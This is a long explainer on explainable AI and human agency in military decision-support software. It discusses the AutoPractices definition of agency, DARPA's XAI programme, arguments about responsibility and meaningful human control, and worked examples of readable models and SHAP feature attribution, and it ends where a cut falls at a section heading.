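# Explainable AI and human agency in military decision support

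## What is military decision support, and what is human agency over it?

Military decision support is software that informs or recommends decisions that a member of the armed forces formally makes. Staffs use it for supply, maintenance, personnel, intelligence and target selection. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which software fits itself to patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers. People often cannot follow how such software gets from its input to its output. Explainable AI is a family of methods for making those outputs understandable to the people who build, use or review the system. Much of the military interest in it comes from concern about human agency, meaning a person's capacity to understand what a system does, decide in time and affect its use.

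### From sensor data to a decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross describes decision support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. Such tools are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program uses a fixed formula, so the same input always gives the same output, and anyone can check the answer by redoing the calculation. Commanders now want help with harder problems. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that this interest is strongest at the operational level of war, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly.

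Suppose a drone films a stretch of road. Detection software marks the patches of each frame that contain an object. Classification labels each patch, for example "rocket launcher" or "lorry", and usually scores how well the image fits the label. Ranking sorts the morning's forty labelled objects, so that a launcher within range of friendly troops is at the top of an analyst's screen and a parked fuel truck is near the bottom. Recommendation proposes what to do about the top entry, for instance which available weapon would destroy it with the least damage to the houses beside it. Software can also help a larger staff compare plans. The planners enter two courses of action (candidate plans) for taking a bridge, and the software simulates how the enemy might respond to each and estimates the time, fuel and casualties involved.

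Nadibaidze and colleagues group the systems by function: some describe data, some predict what will happen, some prescribe an action, and one product can do several of these. All three functions deserve scrutiny, even though a recommendation looks most like a decision, because an error in one can carry into the next. If a system mislabels a lorry as a launcher, the ranking and the choice of weapon will be based on that mistake, and the user may see only the finished list. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that ranking also influences which potential targets a user sees at all.

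Decision support software can also analyse data other than pictures. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that nominates a person as a potential target because data on that person's daily habits correlate with data on existing suspects. An analyst can look at a photograph of a lorry and see that the software has mislabelled it, but has no similarly quick way to check a statistical resemblance between two people's phone records.

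### How support differs from an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still make decisions about it, but in advance and in general terms, such as which types of target it may strike. A decision support system leaves each particular decision to its user. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

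The safeguards differ accordingly. For an autonomous weapon, they are mostly limits on target type, area and duration, plus some means of switching it off. For decision support, they depend almost entirely on whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. The two are also used in different parts of the targeting cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision support can be used in any phase, though its use for setting goals is probably still mostly an aspiration.

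The same equipment can fall on either side of the line, depending on its settings and its crew's orders. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the military debate, argues that criticisms of one type of system do not always transfer to another, and that people should therefore name the exact system they mean. The same advice applies to evidence in favour of a system, since a commander can learn little about software that drafts plans from a good result with software that labels images.

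### What a person needs in order to decide

International initiatives now recognise the principle that humans should have sufficient control over decisions to use force, according to a policy note by Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, for the Hague think tank HCSS (2025). Participants in the debate usually describe this control in terms of a loop. A human *in* the loop must authorise each attack. A human *on* the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto an attack. With the human *off* the loop, the process runs without human authorisation or supervision. Many participants call for meaningful human control, which is control strong enough for a system's effects to reflect people's reasons and for others to trace those effects back to those people.

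Placing a person in the loop does not guarantee human agency. In notes for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) calls it "nominal human control" when people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. She prefers to ask about human agency, because "control" suggests that only the person affects the machine and leaves out how working with the machine affects the person.

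Bode led a project called AutoPractices that tried to make the idea usable. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit published in January, defines human agency as a capacity with three parts, all of them necessary:

- to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects" in the relevant context;
- to deliberate and decide on suitable actions "in a timely manner";
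- to act in a way that "can impact the use of the system".

An invented case shows how each can fail. A targeting officer receives a list of twelve vehicles that software has labelled as rocket launchers. Understanding fails if the developers trained the software on desert images, the fighting has since moved to farmland, and nobody has told the officer that the software now tends to label irrigation rigs as launchers. Deliberation fails if the officer knows about the rigs and wants to compare the list with a second source, but the comparison takes ten minutes and the procedure allows twenty seconds per vehicle. The ability to act fails if the officer has the ten minutes and finds that the seventh vehicle is a rig, but can only accept or refuse the whole list, and refusing it would spare eleven real launchers that are firing on friendly troops. In all three versions the officer approves the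 list, and the approval is logged as a human decision.

Twenty seconds is a plausible assumption. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire.

The definition is imprecise. "Reasonably", "suitable" and "timely" set no threshold, so two armies with very different practices could both claim to meet it. It also assumes that the people involved act in good faith. The project team drew it from a literature review and then worked with 49 specialists in law, technology, politics, military affairs and civil society. The result is a considered working definition, but not a way to measure agency. It is useful because it separates failures that need different fixes. An explanation of why vehicle seven got its label might help the officer who did not know about irrigation rigs,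 but it would not fix the all-or-nothing button.

### Distributed agency and the system's lifecycle

In the invented case, the officer chose among twelve vehicles that something else had already selected. Bode calls this distributed agency. When people work with AI, the capacity to decide and act arises from their interaction, and neither side holds it alone. She draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts anyone or anything involved in a process as a participant. She places practices on a spectrum from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that favour the machine's output.

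Bode challenges a common military assumption that people and machines divide work neatly, each doing what it does best under human direction. Engineers have long drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Bode argues that such lists are flawed because handing a task to a machine also changes the human's remaining task and creates weaknesses that nobody planned for. For example, people are poor at staying alert while they watch a machine that is usually right.

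Bode's account of machine agency does not require software to have intentions, since much of this agency consists of choices that people made earlier, when they labelled data or designed the system. For example, someone set the score above which a vehicle counts as a launcher, and that threshold determined whether the officer saw twelve entries or forty. Bode also insists that the law must be able to hold human beings responsible, so her use of "agency" is not meant to give commanders an excuse, as a sceptic might fear. She worries that the wrong person will be blamed, and uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who remains the official decision-maker in a process they had little influence over. She thinks a shift towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in the nomination of targets.

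If earlier choices shape the final one, human agency over a system has to start with those earlier choices. The AutoPractices toolkit uses a lifecycle of nine stages: the period before development; research and development; procurement; testing; training and fitting the system to its user; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review or retirement. One participant in the project warned that "it might be too late" if people have not exercised agency before the system is used.

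The officer's troubles bear this out. The irrigation rigs were a problem for research and development, the stage at which the toolkit calls for developers to record the limits of their training data and make sure that others read the record. The all-or-nothing button was part of an interface that its designers could have tested with users. Whoever set the tempo gave the officer twenty seconds, and the toolkit lists limits on the overall speed of decision-making among the mechanisms that planners can design in before development starts. Information also has to flow back, and Bode's Geneva notes call for channels through which users can report problems to the people who built the system. Some of the project's participants objected that its definition of agency seemed to describe only the moment of use, though most of their own suggestions concerned the early stages.

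### How people lean on machines, and lose touch

Even a well-informed officer with time to spare may misjudge how far to rely on the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bode calls it one of the best-documented biases in this area and notes that it grows under the pressure and stress typical of war. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine. For example, a commander might ignore a correct warning from software but heed the same warning from a sergeant. The AutoPractices toolkit names both "undertrust" and "overtrust" as problems to manage. A measure that simply raises trust reduces undertrust but worsens overtrust. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

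Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. It tends to fade when people stop doing a task and start watching a machine do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called the "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They write about civilian AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without direct human involvement, and much of their recent evidence comes from software developers. The mechanism they describe is general, but how strongly it affects soldiers is a separate question.

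### Opacity and the DARPA programme

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot in practice follow how it gets from input to output. Even an engineer with full access, who can read every number inside a neural network, may still not know why it labelled a rig as a launcher. As it learns, the network builds its own intermediate quantities, called latent features. There may be thousands or even millions of them, as *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) notes, and few match anything a person has a word for. Blanchard and Bruun add that engineers have few methods for judging when and how such a system might fail. According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI agents add further layers of opacity because several models pass plans and results to one another faster than a user can review them.

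Older AI was easier to follow because it worked by explicit logical steps and could print them out. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that these printouts still fell short of what users needed, since summarizing a system's inner workings is not the same as explaining them. The methods that replaced logic performed far better but were harder to understand. Gunning and Aha illustrate this tension with a chart on which deep learning scores highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while simple decision trees score the reverse. They call the chart "notional", as it illustrates a belief about the field and is not based on measurements.

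DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 to reduce that trade-off. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. Work began in May 2017, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

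DARPA's programme defined explainable AI as AI that can give users the rationale for its output, show them its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The last two abilities are close to the foresight that AutoPractices later included in its definition of agency. DARPA wanted users to understand, "appropriately trust" and effectively manage their systems, and it had two military users in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who must choose which recommendations to pursue when software sifts huge collections of data and many of its recommendations are false alarms. The other was an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to know when to rely on it in later missions. Both should be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, and how to correct an error.

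As the programme neared its end in 2021, its user studies had involved about 12,700 participants. Turek (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them could get in the way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for the field to change direction, partly on the ground that end users often cannot interpret the logic of large neural networks at all, but it still adopts DARPA's user-centred account of what an explanation is for.

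## Why might explanations support agency and responsibility?

DARPA wanted explanations mainly so that people would use their systems better. Philosophers have added a moral argument, which concerns whether anyone can answer for a decision that rests on a machine's advice. It has three premises:

1. People can answer for a decision only if they were able to weigh the reasons for and against it.
2. An opaque system gives advice without showing the reasons behind it.
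3. An explanation supplies those reasons.

If all three are true, an army that expects its officers to answer for decisions made with opaque systems should give those officers explanations. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) develop this argument in detail in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their examples are civilian, and they conclude only that explanations are often the most suitable way to make sure that someone is responsible. By "responsible" they mean that others can fittingly blame or praise the person, which is separate from legal liability and requires more than being able to state one's reasons.

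### Why opaque advice weakens responsibility

People who expect to be blamed for bad decisions have an incentive to decide carefully. Baum and colleagues also appeal to justice. They compare April, a Black applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her race and gender, with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built and chose the system that harmed April, so it seems she should be able to demand an apology from one of them. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the family of a civilian killed in a mistaken strike.

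It may be hard to blame the developers or buyers of a complex system for its errors, because so many people contribute to it that it may be impossible to find one who was at fault. Even careful developers may fail to foresee a bad output caused by an unusual combination of inputs. If they built the best system anyone could build, they did nothing wrong, although it will still make some mistakes. A person who makes each decision and can reject the system's advice is at least a plausible candidate for responsibility. Baum and colleagues accept exceptions to having a person decide where the stakes are low or there is no time to involve anyone, and think self-driving cars might be one. They do not extend this to lethal autonomous weapons.

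A candidate for responsibility must also meet an epistemic condition that philosophers widely discuss: people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert, the manager who follows the hiring system's advice, knows that he is rejecting April. But if a watchdog has accredited the system and he has no sign of its bias, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

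His position is worse when he and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision is arbitrary either way. The targeting officer from the earlier example would be in the same position if the software labeled vehicle seven a launcher and the officer thought it was an irrigation rig. The label might come from a radar signal that the officer had not seen, or merely from the length of a steel boom.

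Baum and colleagues argue that unexplained advice from a system is pointless when the person agrees with it and undermines the person's responsibility when they disagree. The first claim is too strong, because a second opinion that matches one's own can justify more confidence. But their argument depends mainly on cases of disagreement, since that is when advice can change a decision.

Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs a "reason explanation", which states which considerations led to the advice, how much weight each had, and which of them weakened or cancelled others. This would let the officer find out what the disagreement is about. It may be about a fact, for instance if the software's data put a radar beside the vehicle but the officer knows that the radar left yesterday. Or both may have the same facts but weigh them differently, for instance if the software counts a nearby barn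 as a sign of concealment and the officer counts it as a sign of farming. Baum and colleagues prefer this form to an explanation of what change in the input would have changed the advice, because that can leave the role of each fact unclear.

A machine's "reasons" here are just the pieces of information that led to its output. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this usage in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starting from the observation that people use AI systems because they work so well. The explanation must also have fidelity, meaning that it matches what the system computed. If it is plausible but made up, Herbert will know no more about the bias than before.

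### Tracking and tracing

Responsibility can also be explained in terms of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "decision process" to include the machines that people act through, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

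Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for meaningful human control "tracking". The people and machines together must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, a method of checking for children at a target would have to indicate children if, and only if, they were there. A good record does not guarantee this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

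The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

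Neither condition mentions explanations. Engineers can improve tracking by restricting where a system operates, and armies can improve tracing through training. Baum and colleagues note this contrast with their own approach, but they think reason explanations may be one way to achieve meaningful human control. An explanation could reveal that the classifier relies on snow, or correct a commander who overestimates a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this view when they give users a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

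Their account also implies that better control does not guarantee lawful attacks. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful human control over it and is culpable for the attack. Explanations may make it easier to blame such a commander without making the attack lawful.

### Six conditions for human control

Boardman and Butcher (2019) divide human control into more practical parts. Van den Bosch and Roelofs present six conditions from Boardman and Butcher's work, and the table below applies them to the officer who has twenty seconds per vehicle and can only accept or refuse the whole list.

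| The person needs | What an explanation can do for the officer |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Reveal that the label came from the shape of a long boom |
| Ability to predict the system | Help the officer to expect the same mistake at the next farm |
| Understanding of the situation | Point to evidence that the officer missed, such as a radar signal |
| Time to decide | Nothing, and reading it uses up some of the twenty seconds |
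| Freedom to choose otherwise | Nothing, if superiors treat every refusal as a failure |
| Power to change what the system does | Nothing, unless the officer can remove one vehicle from the list |

Explanations therefore mainly support understanding and foresight, the first part of the AutoPractices definition of agency. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, reach a similar view from research on civilian software. They describe agency as a process of forethought, action and then observing the outcome. An explanation is one of several possible first steps because it can improve forethought, but the user still needs controls that work. They ask why a system should explain anything to people who have no satisfactory action available.

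Explanations might support agency and responsibility by helping officers get the software changed later. If officers can show that it keeps mistaking booms for launch tubes, they have a better case for asking its developers for a new interface, although this does not help an officer who has to decide now.

Adenuga and Dodge also warn that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control. They cite a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and would allow dummy controls only where the stakes are low. An officer who reads a clear explanation of each label could similarly feel in charge of a list he or she cannot change. Responsible decisions often need explanations, as the moral argument holds, but explanations alone are not enough to make an army's officers responsible.

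### Would familiarity with the system do more?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explanations are more useful to engineers than to soldiers. He expects explainable AI to help designers build better systems and to help troubleshooters find out why a system went wrong, but he doubts that it does much for the people who take a system into combat.

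Wood argues that those people mainly need predictability. Many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on signals from radar stations and jammers. Users of these missiles must know when they will work and when they will not, but do not have to be able to explain or repair them. Wood applies the same standard to opaque AI. Nobody can foresee exactly what a drone will do while it maps unknown tunnels, just as nobody could with a soldier, but people should be able to predict how the drone will behave if it meets a certain situation.

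Part of Wood's case concerns weapons that operate without supervision. Nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission, and one written beforehand would have to cover too many possible situations. This argument does not apply to decision support, where a person always receives the output. For systems that do involve a person, Wood raises a practical problem. A short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one may take too long to read in combat and may require training in computer science to understand. Some visual explanations also look much the same for a right answer and an absurd one.

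Wood fears that good explanations could also do harm. Commanders may assume that someone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or that any thoughtful person can spot a bad recommendation by reading the reasons for it. Armies might then cut the long training that safe use requires. Officials might treat explainability as a "check box" and approve a system whose behaviour nobody in the unit can predict. Wood presents these as risks and does not measure how often they occur.

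Wood bases his alternative on military animals. The handler of a combat dog has no access to the dog's mind, but after long training together the handler usually knows when it will behave normally and when it may not. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general much better and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that he is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another that he knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it. Wood could tell a stranger that the sniffing gets faster and more frantic when there is food, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs and so would have nothing to compare it with. Wood concludes that opaque military systems should have dedicated handlers, who ideally train with the system from an early stage.

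Wood uses the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an advanced combat system, as a cautionary example. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He attributes the disaster to poor teamwork between crew and machine and between units, and thinks that making the combat system explainable would not have addressed the problem. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the account he quotes also blames a poor interface. A poor interface, like a bad explanation, can fail to give a crew the right information in a usable form.

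The story of Buddy also supports the moral argument more than Wood allows. He writes that *why* the dog is sniffing affects what he is responsible for doing. If Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, Wood should take him to some grass, but if Buddy has found food, Wood must put him on the leash at once. Wood can tell Buddy's reasons because he knows the dog well. Such familiarity can replace a written explanation, but the example does not show that a handler can do without knowing the reasons.

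Another difference is that a dog handler mostly has to judge whether to send the dog in, while an officer using a decision support system has to judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. Knowing that the software labels 95 out of 100 vehicles correctly does not tell the officer whether it has labelled a particular vehicle correctly. Baum and colleagues concede that people can sometimes settle a disagreement by asking who has the better track record. But the person and the system may have equally good records, and for some tasks it is hard to establish whether past choices were right. An update can also change the software suddenly, and the officer's experience with it may then be out of date.

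Wood's objections do not refute the premise that people need access to reasons. But the claim that explanations provide those reasons needs qualifying, because an explanation may mean little to someone who has no experience of how the system normally behaves. Wood accepts that explanations might add something to a well-trained team. His warning applies mainly to armies that would pay for explanations and spend less on training.

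In a 2025 article on meaningful human control, Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems that replace it. This distinction helps identify the decisions for which explanations matter most. If a commander has chosen a target and software works out which weapon can reach it, the commander already knows the reasons for the attack and mainly needs the software to be reliable. If the software nominates the target, it supplies some of the reasons for the attack, and the commander who signs the order may not know them. Ranking falls somewhere between the two because the user chooses from the list, but the software influences what the user looks at first.

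### Human commanders are opaque too

People often cannot give an accurate account of their own decisions. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a military lawyer, uses this to question the idea that armies lose a clear view of the reasons when they hand decisions to machines. She describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. None of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice, and some said they liked the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher sometimes secretly gave them the other picture. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed the swap readily explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

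Kovite suspects that soldiers are no different. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He gave good reasons: five missiles were too few for a real attack, the detection system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite thinks the feeling probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did. She concludes that explainable AI, if it succeeds, could be easier to understand and correct than human judgement.

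People can weigh reasons without observing the causes of their own decisions. If they couldn't, nobody could answer for anything, and the moral argument would fail. Petrov needed to consider whether an attack with five missiles made sense, but he didn't need to know what had happened in his brain. His superiors could consider the same question afterwards. Baum and colleagues similarly observe that people's explanations of their actions are useful even though they simplify far more complex processes.

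One of Kovite's own cases shows both the value and the limits of stated reasons. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That reply assumed they were not civilians, which was what the crew member had asked. Anyone reading the transcript can see this without knowing what the speaker was thinking, but under pressure nobody acted on it.

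Fidelity still matters more for a machine's explanation than this comparison suggests. Officers have some idea of how a tired or frightened colleague is likely to go wrong, and can ask further questions, but they know much less about how a neural network goes wrong and may have only its explanation to go on. If that explanation is a plausible story produced after the fact, the machine has the same defect as the students who liked the box. Kovite's hope depends on engineers avoiding that defect. Her objection leaves the premise about weighing reasons intact, as long as "reasons" means considerations that people can examine and not hidden causes.

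### The most original advice may be the hardest to explain

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators, and the program itself estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. The move proved decisive. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to have it too. Software might, for example, recommend sending a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry. If commanders accept only advice they understand, they may reject the plans that would give them the greatest advantage.

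Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that, in general, the more creative an AI's strategic advice is, the less a commander can understand it at the time. They think that explanations of the most creative advice will often be comforting stories with little connection to how the AI produced it, and that nobody will be able to check them quickly enough in battle. They would rather rely on agreement between several independently developed AI systems analysing the same problem, much as artillery units fire only when independent calculations of the firing data match. The commander would receive advice on which the systems agreed, and people would investigate disagreements.

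Simpson draws a more radical conclusion about responsibility. A commander faced with a surprising plan has little to go on except the system's general reliability, which the people who tested and approved the system are responsible for establishing. Simpson therefore holds those people mainly responsible for the result, so long as the commander uses the system as directed. He extends this to unsurprising advice, and adds that commanders would no longer deserve praise or blame for the result. He also accepts that a harmful outcome may be nobody's fault if the expected benefits justified the risk.

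He then considers a comparison with medicine, where patients may refuse a treatment that no one can explain to them, even if it offers better odds, because the risk is theirs. A commander who refused a better plan for the same reason would impose the extra risk on soldiers and civilians. Simpson therefore holds that commanders have a duty to follow the better plan even if no one can explain it. His argument seriously challenges anyone who values explanations only for the sake of the commander's agency.

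However, the duty applies only insofar as the AI's plan will do better *and the military knows this*. Simpson's own account gives reasons to doubt that the duty will often apply. He points out that training differs from operations because a real enemy responds and adapts, and that nobody can observe what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. No army can test a campaign plan the way a later version of AlphaGo tested its play, in 4.9 million games against itself under fixed rules and with an agreed definition of winning.

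People would also have to agree on what counts as a better plan. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory, which hardly matters in a game. A military system that ignored casualties would be dangerous, and commanders may need an explanation to find out what they would give up by following its plan. Checking whether several systems recommend the same plan would not reveal this if their developers had given them all the same goal. Hill and Blair's comparison with artillery is weaker here, since gunners know what a hit is and can see where the shells land.

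Surprising advice can also sometimes be explained. The European champion Fan Hui, a judge at the match, at first thought move 37 was bad, but later described how it connected all the stones played before it. Finding a good idea can be much harder than recognising one. Simpson himself suggests that the tank might be sent in because enemy infantry are probably absent from the town, and because speed and firepower could dislodge the enemy on the far side before they finish preparing their positions. A commander could understand this reasoning in seconds and send a drone to look for the infantry.

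Some advice may still rest on patterns that nobody can put into a form the commander can use in time. For such advice, the premise that an explanation supplies the reasons is false. The commander can then answer for the decision to rely on the system, including whether others had tested and approved it for that situation. Simpson is probably right that the people who approved the system should answer for the quality of the plan itself.

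## What kinds of explanation can a system give?

How software produces an explanation partly determines whether it gives a commander usable reasons. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, sorts explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as one vessel's threat score, while a global explanation covers how the whole model behaves. The two can differ greatly, as when speed influences threat scores more than any other input across a year of records but one vessel's score depends almost entirely on its heading. The survey also separates models that people can read directly from opaque models that need an added, or "post-hoc", explanation.

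### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the maker published it.

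The three rules look like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found them in the data. It searched for the list of rules, $f$, with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule in the model. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data. Experts in the subject need more time to decide which inputs are meaningful and what would make the model readable.

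A readable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works. The explanation is both local and global, because the user sees the rule that applied and all the others. But users may mistake the rules for facts about the world. For example, rules that a navy derives from traffic in one strait may be wrong in another.

Rudin argues that readable models usually perform as well as opaque ones when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or speed. She calls DARPA's notional chart of performance against explainability "fictional". When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, where a readable model is also harder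 to define. Even there, she thinks designers can build in some readability. Her argument is therefore stronger for software that ranks vessels by speed, heading and distance than for software that finds launchers in drone video.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Engineers can still ask how much each input contributed to an output when the model is too large to read. This is called feature attribution. The best-known tool for it is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced to give every input an importance value for one particular prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the model's score is what they win. The credit for input $i$ is

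$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that every order in which the inputs could join counts equally.

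Suppose a vessel is approaching a convoy. Its threat score is 0.10 with no information, 0.30 with its speed alone, 0.20 with its heading alone and 0.70 with both. Speed raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and by 0.50 if it comes after heading (from 0.20 to 0.70). The credit for speed is the average, 0.35. Heading raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

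An officer would probably see two bars on a screen, one for 0.35 and one for 0.25. The bars don't show that half of the rise comes from the combination. Speed alone adds 0.20 and heading alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only because the vessel is both fast and heading for the convoy, and the Shapley method splits it equally between the two. An officer who knows that the heading is innocent, because the vessel is following a shipping lane, might subtract 0.25 and expect a score of 0.45, but the model gives 0.30 without the heading.

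Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to score a vessel on speed alone, SHAP keeps its real speed, fills in headings from other vessels in a set of background records, and averages the resulting scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that how to treat missing inputs is a modelling decision. Speed could receive different credit if the background records describe fishing boats rather than past attackers, and the officer may not know which the developers chose.

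The number of groups also doubles with each new input. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation needs more than 500,000 groups for each one, so SHAP usually works from samples. Hwang and colleagues reran it on the same models and cases to see whether the results changed. For one neural network and one large set of credit records, the input ranked most important differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top input stayed the same about 96% of the time. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across several runs, but this is slow. A single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case.

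Exact calculation would not remove every problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output and the second makes no difference, yet the exact SHAP credit is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The first gets no credit because it raises the average output by 0.25 when it is added before the second input and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added after, so the two effects cancel.

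SHAP measures average shifts in a score, not what guarantees an output, but an officer who reads "heading: 0" will conclude that heading did not matter. Létoffé and colleagues propose a version of SHAP that gives credit only to inputs that help to guarantee the output. They compared its ranking of the top five inputs with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a scale on which 1 means identical. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small, simple dataset to about zero on images of handwritten digits. SHAP took less than a tenth of a second on the easiest datasets and 281 seconds on the digits.

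### Counterfactuals and similar cases

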